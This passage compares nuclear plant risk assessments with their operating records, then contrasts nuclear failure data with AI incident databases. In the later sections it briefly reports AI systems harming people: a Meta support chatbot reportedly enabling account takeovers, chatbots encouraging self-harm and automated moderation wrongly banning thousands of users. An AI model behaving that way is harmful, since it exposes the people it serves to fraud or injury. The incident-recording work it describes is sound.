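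Siu and colleagues used only the first reading in their own review of ten storm and flood incidents. One occurred at the St. Lucie plant in Florida on 9 January 2014. Heavy rain fell while a drain was blocked, and water backed up into a pipe tunnel. It then flowed through conduits (pipes that carry cables) that should have had flood barriers and into a building that houses safety equipment. The reactor stayed at power, and the plant lost no equipment needed for a safe shutdown. The review shows why the incident is still of interest, and we can compare its facts with the questions an analyst might ask.

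| What happened at St. Lucie | What to check in the PRA |
|---|---|
| The rain overwhelmed a partly blocked drainage system, though the water never reached the flood level that the plant was designed for | Did the analysts dismiss floods below the design level as harmless? |
| Water came in through conduits with no flood barriers | Can a barrier be missing from the start, or only fail at random? |
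| The written flood procedure did not stop the flooding, so the crew devised another way to drain the water | Does the model allow for improvised action, and how likely is it to succeed? |
| Staff did some of the work outdoors in heavy rain and gusts | Do the human error probabilities take account of the weather? |

The missing barriers are the hardest of these to model. They had been absent since modifications to the plant in 1978 and 1982, and inspectors who walked through the plant in 2012 to check its flood protection did not notice. Analysts often assume that standby equipment fails at random and stays broken until the next test, which does not describe a seal that nobody fitted and an inspection missed. Siu and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty is mostly about what state the plant is in. If analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a seal is missing, the plant is probably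 sound, but if the seal is missing, every flood that reaches the gap will get in, rather than one in ten. As with design faults, analysts can give a probability to each possible state of the plant.

Other incidents in the set included scenarios that would be easy to leave out of a PRA. At Cruas in France in 2009, vegetation blocked the cooling-water intake, and Unit 4 lost all its service water and Units 2 and 3 lost part of theirs. At Maanshan in Taiwan in 2001, salt spray cut the outside power, and one diesel generator started but then tripped. Smoke from an electrical fault kept staff away from the switchgear they needed to restore the other generator. The unit had no AC power for about two hours, until staff connected a spare diesel. Several storms also slowed repairs by destroying things that PRAs do not usually include, such as telephones, lighting, vehicles and spare parts.

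The method has limits. Siu and colleagues chose their ten incidents partly because information about them was available, so the set cannot show how common any of these problems is. Many of their findings repeated lessons that other reviews had already drawn. The fire review also took a lot of work, much of it finding original documents. A list of missing features does not show which of them would change the core damage frequency, because finding that out requires adding the feature to a model and recalculating.

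### Human error in events and in models

In a study that Lochbaum cited in 2000, researchers at the national laboratory in Idaho compared 20 operating events with PRAs. Human performance accounted for over 90 percent of the events' importance, but 5 to 8 percent of the risk in PRAs. Taken at face value, this means the models of the time missed most of the danger from human error.

The two percentages are not directly comparable. Importance here means how much an event raised the probability of core damage, so the first percentage describes 20 incidents in which something had already gone wrong. The second is a share of all the risk in a model, including the risk from accidents that have never started.

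An incident can also fall under different categories in an investigation and in a PRA. Suppose that bad fuel disables both diesels at the hypothetical plant because a technician ordered the wrong kind. An investigator would call that a human error, but a PRA would normally include it in the common-cause failure probability for diesels, so the risk is in the model under a different heading.

These percentages also need not add up to 100. At the hypothetical plant, core damage requires both diesels to fail and the crew to be too slow to restore power. The accident would not happen if the diesels never failed or if the crew were never too slow, so diesel failure and human error each account for 100 percent of the risk. If human error accounts for 90 percent of the risk, equipment failure can therefore still account for much more than 10 percent.

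Real omissions may still explain some of the difference. The researchers also found that most of the important human failings were missing from the PRAs, and this finding does not depend on how anyone calculates the percentages. An analyst can identify the gaps by checking which failings the model includes neither by name nor within an equipment failure rate.

### A search for atypical accidents

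The chemical industry has a more formal way to use old incidents. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the vapour cloud exploded. Safety planning for such depots had concentrated on large fires, although petrol vapour had already exploded at other depots. Researchers later developed DyPASI, the Dynamic Procedure for Atypical Scenarios Identification, to find recorded types of accident that a standard hazard study misses.

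Analysts using DyPASI begin with the usual diagrams of what could cause an accident at the site and what could follow. They then search accident records and technical literature for incidents involving similar substances and equipment, and rank the results by relevance and severity. If a scenario is missing from the diagrams, they add it and consider what would prevent it. They repeat the search as new records appear, so they can update the list of scenarios without waiting for an accident at the site itself.

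Analysts can miss relevant records in this search because different sources may describe the same event in different words. Siu and colleagues had this problem with the storms they studied. A nuclear event report may describe the effect on the plant as "flooding", while a weather report from the same day describes a "storm" and may never use the word "flood".

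## Do predicted failure rates match the operating record?

Analysts can also check a PRA by comparing its failure probabilities with years of operating experience. In the 1990s, NRC contractors did this for the systems that supply emergency cooling water. For one such system, about half the plants' estimates were close to the recorded failure rate, and the rest were less than a third of it. Critics have made the same comparison for whole reactors, but there have been so few accidents that the result depends heavily on which ones they count.

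### Rebuilding a system's reliability from reports

Many boiling-water reactors have a high-pressure coolant injection system, a single pump driven by steam from the reactor. If the water level falls while the reactor is still at high pressure, the pump starts automatically and a valve opens to let water into the vessel. In *High-Pressure Coolant Injection (HPCI) System Performance, 1987–1993*, Grant, Roesener and colleagues (1995) used the records of 23 US plants to estimate how often the system fails.

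They searched the licensee event reports and found 240 cases in which the system did not meet its requirements. In 145 of them, it could not have injected water. The others were lesser problems, such as a late test. To turn failures into probabilities, they also counted the times the system had been called on to work. There were 63 real demands, when the water level had fallen, and 111 of the thorough tests that plants run about every 18 months.

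The team could use only the failures that happened on those occasions, fewer than a fifth of the 145. Many of the others were electrical faults that alarms revealed while the pump was idle. This check on the PRAs therefore leaves out most of the recorded failures itself, because nobody could say how many demands to divide them by.

| What goes wrong | Failures and opportunities | Estimated probability |
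|---|---|---|
| System is out of service for maintenance or testing | 1 in 63 | 0.023 |
| System fails to start (injection valve excluded) | 11 in 170 | 0.060 |
| Injection valve fails to open | 1 in 59 | 0.025 |
| System starts but stops too soon | 7 in 167 | 0.042 |
| Injection valve fails to reopen later | 3 in about 19 | 0.20 |

The estimates differ a little from the raw ratios because the team used Bayesian methods. For the comparison with the PRAs, it left out the last row, which most PRAs did not model. It also ignored quick fixes by the crew, which PRAs usually count elsewhere. The system then works only if none of the first four failures occurs, so the probability that it fails is

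1 − (0.977 × 0.940 × 0.975 × 0.958) ≈ 0.14,

or about one demand in seven.

The plants' own PRAs put this probability between 0.027 and 0.18. One PRA gave too little information to compare. Twelve of the other 22 estimates were within about a factor of two of the plant's operating experience, and six of those were slightly too high. The remaining ten were too low by factors of three to five, and all fell below the uncertainty range that Grant and colleagues calculated from operating experience.

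### Three reasons for a low estimate

In eight of the ten cases, the main cause was the probability that the pump would stop after starting. Grant and colleagues found a likely explanation in the PRA for the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Many analysts had taken their failure rates from a common industry database. It included all the failures, but its compilers had apparently divided pump failures by the hours the plant had run instead of the hours the pump had run. A standby pump may run for ten hours in a year when the reactor runs for 8,000, so one failure would give a rate of 1 in 8,000 per hour instead of 1 in 10.

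The Peach Bottom analysts recalculated the rate using pump hours and got 0.0053 per hour. Over the 5 to 24 hours that PRAs typically assume the pump must run, that rate gives a failure probability of roughly 3 to 13 percent. Thirteen other plants had used 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The true gap may be even wider, because most real demands lasted only a few minutes. A pump that ran for ten minutes counts as a success in the record, although it might not have lasted a day.

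A second cause was data from the wrong equipment. Analysts for the Quad Cities plant in Illinois estimated the injection valve's failure probability from motor-operated valves in several systems, which failed 46 times in 31,652 demands (0.15 percent). Grant and colleagues doubted that many of those valves had opened under conditions like those in a real injection. But their own estimate of 2.5 percent was based on a single failure.

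Only the third cause was a failure missing from the models. The system pumps in more water than most incidents require, so the crew soon has to cut the flow, often by closing the injection valve, which must reopen when the water level drops. Most PRAs assumed that the valve opens only once. In service, it failed to reopen three times in about 19 attempts. If it must reopen, the probability that the system fails rises from 0.056 to 0.24, even after accounting for quick fixes by the crew. Two PRAs modeled the equipment used for manual control, but their analysts put the valve's failure probability at about 0.001, 200 times lower than operating experience indicates.

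All three mistakes make the estimate too low, and a reviewer who saw only the ratio could not tell them apart. Correcting the first requires a new denominator, and correcting the second requires data from more similar valves. Only the third requires a new branch in the fault tree.

Later data weakened one of these findings. The NRC's *High-Pressure Coolant Injection Executive Summary*, which extends the study to 1998, gives the valve a 0.6 percent chance of failing to open the first time, based on 79 demands. The study's usual method would give that figure if there had been no failures, so the analysts had presumably reclassified the earlier one. On the new figure, the Quad Cities estimate was too low by a factor of about four instead of 17. The analysts also changed the count for reopening to two failures in 12 demands, although the period was five years longer. The estimated probability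 of failing to reopen is still about 20 percent, but it depends on how the analysts interpreted a handful of reports.

The PRAs' data still gave an average probability of system failure about one-third of that seen in operating experience, though the NRC warns that those data came from the 1980s. The NRC also explains that routine tests had not exposed the reopening problem because the quarterly tests open the valve only once and without the stresses of a real injection.

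### Too high for one pump, too low for another

Pressurised-water reactors depend on auxiliary feedwater to supply the steam generators when the normal supply fails. Most plants have two or more pumps for this, driven by electric motors, steam turbines or, at a few plants, diesel engines. Poloski, Grant and colleagues (1998), in *Auxiliary/Emergency Feedwater System Reliability, 1987–1995*, compared operating experience with the PRAs at 72 plants.

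The study found 1,117 real demands and no failure of a whole system, so to compare the systems it had to combine the failure rates of their parts in a fault tree, as a PRA does. For the PRAs' usual 24-hour run, the average failure probability was 2.1 × 10⁻³ with rates from operating experience, about six times the 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ calculated with the PRAs' own rates.

One reason was the water supply, which all the pumps share. Most PRAs treated it as almost perfectly reliable because they considered only faults such as a ruptured tank or a valve that closed by itself. At one plant, staff had isolated the main storage tank because it leaked, and they believed a second tank was 95 percent full. Its level recorder had broken, and the tank was about 65 percent full. When two pumps started, the pressure at their inlets was too low, and the system switched automatically to a backup supply. That water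 carried clams and sludge, which clogged the valves to two of the four steam generators.

Poloski and colleagues counted this as one failure of the supply in just over 1,100 demands. Their model left out backup supplies, partly because some plants have none, so their estimate is too pessimistic for plants that do. The incident still reveals two gaps in the PRAs, which generally considered neither a false level reading nor dirty backup water.

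The other reason was the turbine-driven pumps, which failed three times in 371 hours of running. The PRAs' average failure rate was about five times lower. At one plant, the pump had failed once in 60 hours, or 0.017 per hour. The analysts decided this was too little data to use alone and adopted an industry-wide rate of 0.00002 per hour, more than 800 times lower. They reported the failure, but it had no effect on the result.

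The sixfold gap may be overstated, however. Most of the running failures happened within an hour of starting, yet Poloski and colleagues applied the same hourly rate for 24 hours. If a pump that survives its first hour is likely to keep running, they overestimated the chance of failure. The coolant injection study probably underestimated it, because it used the failure probability from short runs without increasing it for longer ones.

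The PRAs had a simpler mistake for the few diesel-driven pumps. They listed a probability of 0.0008 that the pump would stop during a demand, but the source they cited listed 0.0008 per hour, or about 2 percent over 24 hours.

The PRAs gave a motor-driven pump and its valves an average failure probability of 1.5 percent, about twice the rate in service. They overestimated failures to start by a factor of about three and time out of service for maintenance by a factor of about four.

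Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. An earlier study of power cuts put the probability of losing two turbine-driven pumps together at 0.002, and operating experience gave 0.0023. But the study used a failure probability of 4 percent for each pump and 1 in 10,000 per demand for a common cause that disabled both. The record suggested 2 percent for each pump and about 21 in 10,000 for the common cause. An owner who trusted the earlier study would have tried to make each pump more reliable, which would have done little about the common causes behind most of the risk.

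In its October 2000 reply to Lochbaum, the NRC's advisory committee wrote that plants' estimates were sometimes higher than operating experience and sometimes lower. The errors did go both ways, but not evenly. For coolant injection, no PRA's estimate was too high by 50% or more, while ten were too low by a factor of three or more. For auxiliary feedwater, the estimates for the motor-driven pumps were too high, but the average for the whole system was still too low.

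Siu and colleagues take a more favourable view, writing that PRA estimates and operating statistics were "reasonably consistent" for four of the five system types the NRC had compared by 1998. Limited data hindered the fifth comparison. They also report general agreement for individual components. A threefold difference may well count as reasonable consistency when both estimates are uncertain. But if a system's real failure probability is three times the PRA's figure, every accident sequence that depends on that system's failure is three times as likely as the PRA estimates.

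### How surprising is the observed count?

A ratio does not show whether a difference could be due to chance. For that, an analyst can calculate how many failures the PRA would lead one to expect, m, and then ask how often chance alone would produce at least the observed number, k. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, the probability is

P(k or more) = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

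The PRAs' average failure rate for turbine-driven feedwater pumps was 0.0017 per hour. In 371 hours that gives an expected 0.63 failures, and there were three. The probability of three or more is

1 − e^(−0.63) × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63²/2) ≈ 0.026.

A result like this would occur by chance about once in 38 comparisons, so it is good but not overwhelming evidence that the rate was too low.

The evidence about the injection valve is much stronger. Two PRAs used a failure probability of 0.001 per attempt to reopen it. At that rate, 19 attempts should produce an average of 0.019 failures, and the chance of three or more is about one in a million. Grant and colleagues thought the number of attempts could be anywhere from 11 to 46, but even with 46, the chance is only about 1 in 60,000.

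The test is less reliable when someone chooses a case because it is striking. The plant whose turbine-driven pump failed once in 60 hours had a PRA that implied 0.0012 failures in that time, so the chance of even one was about 1 in 800. But 68 of the plants had turbine-driven pumps. If all of them had used the same rate and run their pumps for the same time, the chance of at least one failure among them would have been about 8 percent.

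### Three reports on a backup shutdown system

Selection also affects the case of standby liquid control in *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum 2000), the report that attacked the six assumptions. This is the backup shutdown system that had been useless for years at Big Rock Point. The owner of the Susquehanna plant had calculated that the system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. Lochbaum pointed out that at that rate, 35 boiling-water reactors, each testing the system between once a month and once a quarter, should together see a failure only every 40 to 119 years. He found three reports between December 1996 and August 1998 in "a cursory check" of the NRC's files.

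There would have been at most about 700 tests in those 20 months, so the expected number of failures is 0.042, and the chance of three or more failures is about 1 in 80,000. However, Lochbaum based the 20-month period on the reports he found. If the three were the only failures in ten years, the expected number would be 0.25 and the chance would still be only about 1 in 450.

The reports themselves are harder to count. At Big Rock Point, routine tests had never revealed the severed pipe, so it does not belong in a count of failed tests. The other two reports, from the FitzPatrick plant in New York and from Susquehanna itself, describe both pumps as "inoperable", meaning that they did not meet their formal requirements, though they might still have worked. In the coolant injection study, about 40 percent of such cases were not failures.

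The fairest test uses only Susquehanna, since its owner produced the estimate. Monthly tests at two reactors over 15 years come to 360 tests, with 0.022 failures expected at the owner's estimated rate. The chance of at least one failure was therefore about 2 percent. If the pumps could not have worked, the incident casts doubt on the owner's estimate, but it is much weaker evidence than the figure of 1 in 80,000 suggests.

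Big Rock Point matters more for how long the fault lasted. Thirty-five reactors running for 20 years make 700 reactor-years. If one of them has no working backup for 13 of those years, the average probability that the system is unavailable is

13 / 700 ≈ 0.019,

or about 300 times the owner's figure. One long fault at one plant produces nearly all of that average, so it is a poor estimate for any other plant. Even so, a test that counts failures treats a fault that lasts 13 years the same as one that lasts a day.

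Counts also say little when a failure is very rare. With the PRAs' average probability of failure for auxiliary feedwater, the expected number of whole-system failures in 1,117 demands is 0.38, and the chance of none is 68 percent. If the probability were six times higher, the chance of none would still be about 10 percent. (The real runs were also mostly much shorter than 24 hours, which makes the lack of failures even less informative.)

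### Do eight accidents rule out the industry's estimates?

In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014), Suvrat Raju, a physicist in India, applied similar reasoning to whole reactors. He looked at three designs that India had bought or planned to buy. The suppliers or operators claimed core damage frequencies of 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year for the French EPR, 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for the American AP1000 and 10⁻⁷ for the Russian VVER.

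He compared these with the accidents at commercial reactors up to the end of 2012. He counted eight in which a significant amount of fuel had melted: three at Fukushima, two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany. The world's reactors had by then run for 15,247 reactor-years, so the observed rate was about 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, more than 700 times the figure for the EPR.

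Raju then calculated the probability that the true rate was as low as the suppliers claimed. He began with a flat prior, which treats all accident rates as equally plausible before anyone looks at the record, and updated it with the eight accidents. For a claimed rate r and T reactor-years, let m = rT. After n accidents, the probability that the true rate is r or less is

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mⁿ/n!).

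This is the earlier formula with one extra accident, so with a flat prior the answer equals the chance of seeing nine or more accidents at the claimed rate. For the EPR, m is about 0.011 and the result is 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Raju concluded that the accident record was "overwhelming evidence" of serious flaws in PRA methodology.

He also tested whether improvements in safety could rescue the estimates. When he let the accident rate fall steadily as the industry gained experience, the probability for the EPR rose to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is still negligible. But he had assumed that safety could have improved by a factor of 50 at most. Even with the full 50, a current rate of 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ would imply only about 0.14 accidents in the entire record. To expect eight, the industry would have had to become about 6,500 times safer. Raju is right that gradual progress on that scale is hard to believe. (He misdates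 Three Mile Island to 1977, which affects only this part of the calculation.)

He treated differences between countries similarly. If French reactors were twice as safe as the world average, for example, each reactor-year in other countries would count as two in his estimate of the French rate. A factor of two makes little difference to a result with so many zeros.

### The NRC's reply

Siu and colleagues object that worldwide counts treat different reactors as interchangeable. They don't address Raju's paper, but the objection applies to it. Reactors differ in design, site and regulation, and owners altered many plants after Three Mile Island and in response to PRAs.

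Analysts disagree about which accidents to count. Siu and colleagues list two estimates by Cochran. His 2011 estimate used 11 accidents and came to 8 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Without the events he marked as questionable, his 2012 data contain six accidents and give 4 × 10⁻⁴. The six include the accident at Fermi 1 in Michigan, which Raju excluded as experimental, but not those at Saint-Laurent or Greifswald. Kaiser counted only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, treating Fukushima as a single event, and got 2 × 10⁻⁴, with a 95 percent range from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.2 × 10⁻⁴.

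Some of these disagreements concern the meaning of core damage. The NRC's definition requires enough damage that the radioactive material, if it escaped, could significantly affect public health. At Saint-Laurent in 1969, 50 kilograms of fuel melted, which might not qualify. But a broader definition can make PRA harder to defend. In one major NRC study, a pressurised-water reactor counted as damaged once the water fell to the top of the fuel and nobody expected to restore the level soon. A PRA with that definition includes accidents that stop short of melting, so the core damage frequency it predicts should be higher than the frequency of melted cores.

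Raju counts the accidents at the three Fukushima reactors separately because each reactor contributes to the total of reactor-years. That is correct for an average rate, but his probability formula also requires the accidents to be independent, and a single tsunami caused all three. He also repeats the calculation with Fukushima as one accident, which he considers incorrect, and the probability for the EPR is still only 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

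### Which assumption carries the result?

The table below repeats the calculation with other predictions and accident counts. It shows the chance of seeing at least the observed number of accidents in 15,247 reactor-years. The second and third predictions are the median and roughly the highest of the recent PRA results for US plants that Siu and colleagues collected.

| Predicted core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of 8 or more | Chance of 6 or more | Chance of 3 or more |
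|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ (EPR) | 0.011 | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ (median US plant) | 0.76 | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 7,000 | 4% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ (highest US plants) | 1.5 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.5% | 20% |

Most of the mismatch comes from the choice of prediction. Raju tested figures for new designs against accidents at old reactors, and no EPR or AP1000 was running by the end of 2012. Using the median prediction for existing US plants instead raises the calculated chance of eight accidents by a factor of about 300 trillion. The suppliers had not claimed that Chernobyl or Saint-Laurent was as safe as an EPR, so the smallest numbers in the table are not evidence against the suppliers' claims.

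The second row is a more serious problem for the industry. If reactors worldwide had been as safe as the median US plant in recent PRAs, eight independent accidents would be almost impossible and six very unlikely. Three accidents, Kaiser's count, would have a 4 percent chance, so the conclusion depends on which accidents count. Either the world's reactors have on average been more dangerous than today's US plants, an explanation the NRC would readily accept, or the US figures are too low, and the worldwide record is not enough to determine which.

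The US record alone avoids mixing countries but contains only one accident. At the median figure, 0.19 accidents would be expected in about 3,840 reactor-years, with a 17 percent chance of at least one. The record is therefore no reason to reject the PRAs, but it gives them little support, since a true rate five times higher would make one accident the most likely outcome or close to it.

An accident-free record is weak evidence of safety. Indian officials had cited the country's clean record as proof that its reactors were safe, but Raju showed that, with a flat prior, 394 reactor-years without a major accident justified only 33 percent confidence that the accident rate was below one per thousand reactor-years. The core damage frequency claimed for the EPR is about one accident per 1.4 million reactor-years, which is too low for any realistic amount of operation to confirm.

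The claim therefore depends almost entirely on the model, including its list of scenarios. A missing scenario also causes a larger proportional error when the estimate is very low. One with a frequency of one in a million per reactor-year would more than double the total for an EPR, but would add only 2 percent to the total for the median US plant.

None of this shows that omitted incidents caused the gap between the PRAs and the accident record. The Fukushima PRAs left out tsunamis, so a missing scenario clearly contributed there. The 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent happened six years before the first comprehensive PRA of a nuclear plant, so it hardly counts as a failed prediction. To find out how much omissions contributed, researchers would have to check each accident against that reactor's own PRA, if it had one.

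## How do AI incident records differ from nuclear reliability data?

Researchers could check PRAs against the record of cooling pumps because it included the number of starts as well as the failures. AI incident collections usually include only failures, mainly those that reached the news.

### From a failed pump to a failure rate

Suppose that a motor-driven cooling pump at a US plant does not start during a routine test. The owner would not usually send the NRC a licensee event report, because the plant has other pumps for the job. It would enter the failure in a database that INPO, the industry body, runs for its members. All US plants report equipment failures there, as St. Germain describes. (The database has been called EPIX and ICES, and is now IRIS.)

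In 2014 it listed over a million devices, about 140,000 of them classed as key components. Someone has to decide which device failed. If a faulty circuit breaker kept the pump from starting, the failure could belong to the pump or to the breaker, depending on where analysts draw the component's boundary. They have to draw it in the same place for every plant, or they will count some breaker failures twice and miss others.

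INPO passes its data to Idaho National Laboratory every quarter under a contract with the NRC. Plant staff do not write the records for PRAs, so engineers at the laboratory read the ones they need and assign each a standard failure mode. This record would be a failure to start, so analysts would count it against the number of starts rather than running hours. A second engineer checks every record, and twice a year the software selects a random sample for another review.

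The same failure may appear in several documents. The laboratory files them by plant and date, so an engineer who codes one sees the others from that day and is less likely to count the failure twice. If two pumps failed, the engineers also check for a common-cause failure, which they count only if the pumps failed close enough together that the system might not have worked.

Finally, the laboratory needs the exposure, which INPO's database records as equipment starts and running hours. For the plant as a whole, owners file monthly operating reports, and staff at the NRC's operations centre phone every plant each morning to ask about its status. The laboratory can then calculate an industry-average failure rate for that type of pump, and the NRC publishes it.

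This record-keeping is extensive, but it has gaps. In a 2017 talk, St. Germain said that the raw failure records can be inconsistent and that some utilities supply much more than the NRC's performance index requires. Outsiders cannot check the records, because INPO treats them as proprietary and the NRC may publish only industry averages. St. Germain said the latest updated averages available were for 2010. Data on fires are weak because plants do not necessarily have to report them to the NRC. St. Germain advised using the agency's fire study only for the types of fire and their trends, and referred analysts who needed frequencies to a separate EPRI database.

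Good records also do not stop people from misusing them, as the compilers did who apparently divided pump failures by the plant's running hours.

### From a hijacked account to a database entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of harms in which AI reportedly played a part. Its Incident 1510, dated 31 May 2026, concerns a Meta support chatbot that reportedly enabled takeovers of high-profile Instagram accounts. Atherton (2026) lists it in *AI Incident Roundup* among the incidents added to the database between May and July.

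Meta did not have to report anything to the AI Incident Database. Members of the public submit sources, mostly news articles, and an editor decides whether they describe an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to check whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the event, whether somebody suffered or nearly suffered harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge the cause, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They record public allegations and do not rule on whether every claim is true.

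The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and names the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the system. The form has no separate field for the system's version, the cause, the severity or the number of uses. An editor can include these in the description only if a source gives them. To calculate a failure rate for the support bot, an analyst would need to know how many requests for account help it had received. Twenty takeovers would be a rate of 1 in 100 if there had been 2,000 requests, but 1 in a million if there had been 20 million.

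Causes are just as hard to recover. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, for which the recorded cause was "distributional bias". That is about as useful as coding a pump failure as "mechanical". Developers can collect much fuller data on their own systems, but they don't share it. Nuclear plant owners also keep their failure records private, but they send them to a laboratory that codes all owners' records the same way, and AI developers have no such laboratory.

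AIID's treatment of near misses would bother a nuclear analyst most. In nuclear data, a pump that fails in a test counts as a failure, and tests supplied most of the trials in the coolant injection study. AIID editors normally exclude model errors confined to testing, as well as demonstrated security flaws that nobody has exploited. They count a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. A PRA analyst would want both events recorded, because the automatic shutdown might not work next time.

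AIID incidents can also involve very different amounts of harm, but each adds one to the count. In Incident 1477, scammers reportedly used a fake picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee. In Incident 1585, Discord's automatic moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

### The other collections

Three other collections often appear beside the AIID. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also relies on human reviewers. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes its definition of an incident as a sudden event "that becomes public", which excludes AI failures that nobody publicises.

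The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically gathers news stories about incidents, in which AI contributed to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. Each entry lists details such as the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, along with a machine-written reason for including it. One entry concerns the funding of a satellite network for gathering electronic intelligence. According to the attached reason, nobody had reported any harm, and the story is classed as a hazard. Including it is rather like listing the purchase of a pump among pump failures, although users can filter out hazards.

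The fourth collection contains no new incidents. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that takes 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and uses a language model to classify them by risk, cause and severity. Adding its total to the AIID's would count the same events twice. The tracker's severity ratings, which cover ten categories of harm, are not in the basic AIID entries. The AIID described the original tool as a proof of concept. According to an older page, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, 35 percent of incidents would count as "high risk" under EU law, while the current MIT page puts the share at 26 percent. New incidents or changes to the classifier could explain the drop.

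The AIID had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three independent collections, the AIID, the AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, in September. After screening out the OECD's hazards and removing duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor. A researcher who relied on the two hand-edited collections would have missed about two-thirds of the total. Some of that gap comes from the OECD's broader definition, but probably not all of it.

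| | US nuclear component failures | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Owners must report specified events to the NRC; all plants also report equipment failures to INPO | Nobody has to report to the public databases |
| What counts | A component does not do a defined job, in service or in a test | AI contributes to harm or near harm; the OECD adds hazards |
| Severity | Analysts can calculate the effect on the core damage frequency | A language model assigns MIT's ratings |
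| Exposure | Starts, running hours and reactor-years, with some gaps | Rarely known |
| Version of the system | Device identifiers, often missing for digital equipment | A product or model name, if a source gives one |
| Cause | Engineers code it, though often as "unknown" for digital equipment | Whatever journalists, courts or companies reveal |
| Independence of reports | Engineers group documents by plant and date | Editors group articles by event, but a campaign and one event within it can each have an entry |
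| Stability over time | Analysts sometimes reclassify old failures | Editors keep adding old incidents and revising entries |

The version matters more for an AI system than for a pump. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that a provider can change an AI system without notifying the companies that use it. Two incidents a month apart may therefore involve the same product name but different software, and a failure rate that combined them would describe neither version.

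Even the names in an entry depend on who filled it in. When hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AIID listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues instead use EU law's definition of a deployer, which excludes people who use an AI system privately.

### How much do editors and the press affect the count?

The AIID added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, according to an earlier roundup by Atherton, and 148 between May and July 2026, a rise of 37 percent. But at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there, so he searched the local press and worked backwards through older stories. Without those 15 incidents, the rise would have been 23 percent.

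Most of the new entries also describe older incidents. Only about a third of the first 122 in the batch are dated between May and July 2026, and one dates from January 2020. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AIID's totals for past years keep changing because older incidents are added later. Atherton tells readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. His search was worthwhile because it preserved incidents that had received little or no attention abroad, and it suggests that a similar search in another small country would find more such incidents.

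Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why a raw count is so hard to read. It combines three quantities, which can be written as

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × probability that a harm is recorded.

Suppose use of AI doubled during the AIID's 37 percent rise, while the probability of recording a harm stayed the same. Harms per use would then have fallen by about a third, since 1.37/2 is roughly 0.69. They would have fallen just as much if use had stayed the same and journalists had become twice as likely to report a harm. The count alone is consistent with both scenarios and many others, including some in which AI became more dangerous.

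Mengesha and colleagues tried to count the conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries in the AIID for 2024, representing two cases, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were about individual people and three were about safety tests, so most of the total probably comes from the other three, which were composite reports. One of these was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so a single company disclosure can apparently add more cases to the count than all the individual stories the press found.

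Several other researchers have described how news coverage distorts the databases. Li and colleagues found malicious use in 198 of 499 incidents involving generative AI. They suspect that deepfake impersonations are over-reported because they are sensational and easy to understand. Problems during development attract less attention, and people who secretly use AI at work have good reason to hide it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produce an event to report. Every account in that collection came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than from a child.

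The bias may also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an index for insurers, notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while routine use makes each failure less newsworthy. It suggests that under-reporting is the much larger effect, but only as a suspicion. Nobody can measure the effect properly without an independent record of incidents the press missed.

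Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They could find out when the harm began for only 1,036 of them and had to use the date in the database for the other 865, or 45 percent. An analyst needs the date of the harm to work out which version of a system was running or how many people were using it.

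### Can modellers test their estimates on past incidents?

A PRA analyst can compare a predicted failure rate with later experience. People who build risk models for AI want to do the same, which they call backtesting. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the obstacles. They were mainly concerned with catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and some ways people could lose control of an AI system.

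The participants worried about reporting bias, including developers' tendency to publicise successes and not failures. They also found the records too coarse. A report may establish that an attack happened but omit the attackers' tools and the AI's capabilities. A modeller who has split an attack into ten steps, each with its own probability, learns very little from a record that covers only the outcome.

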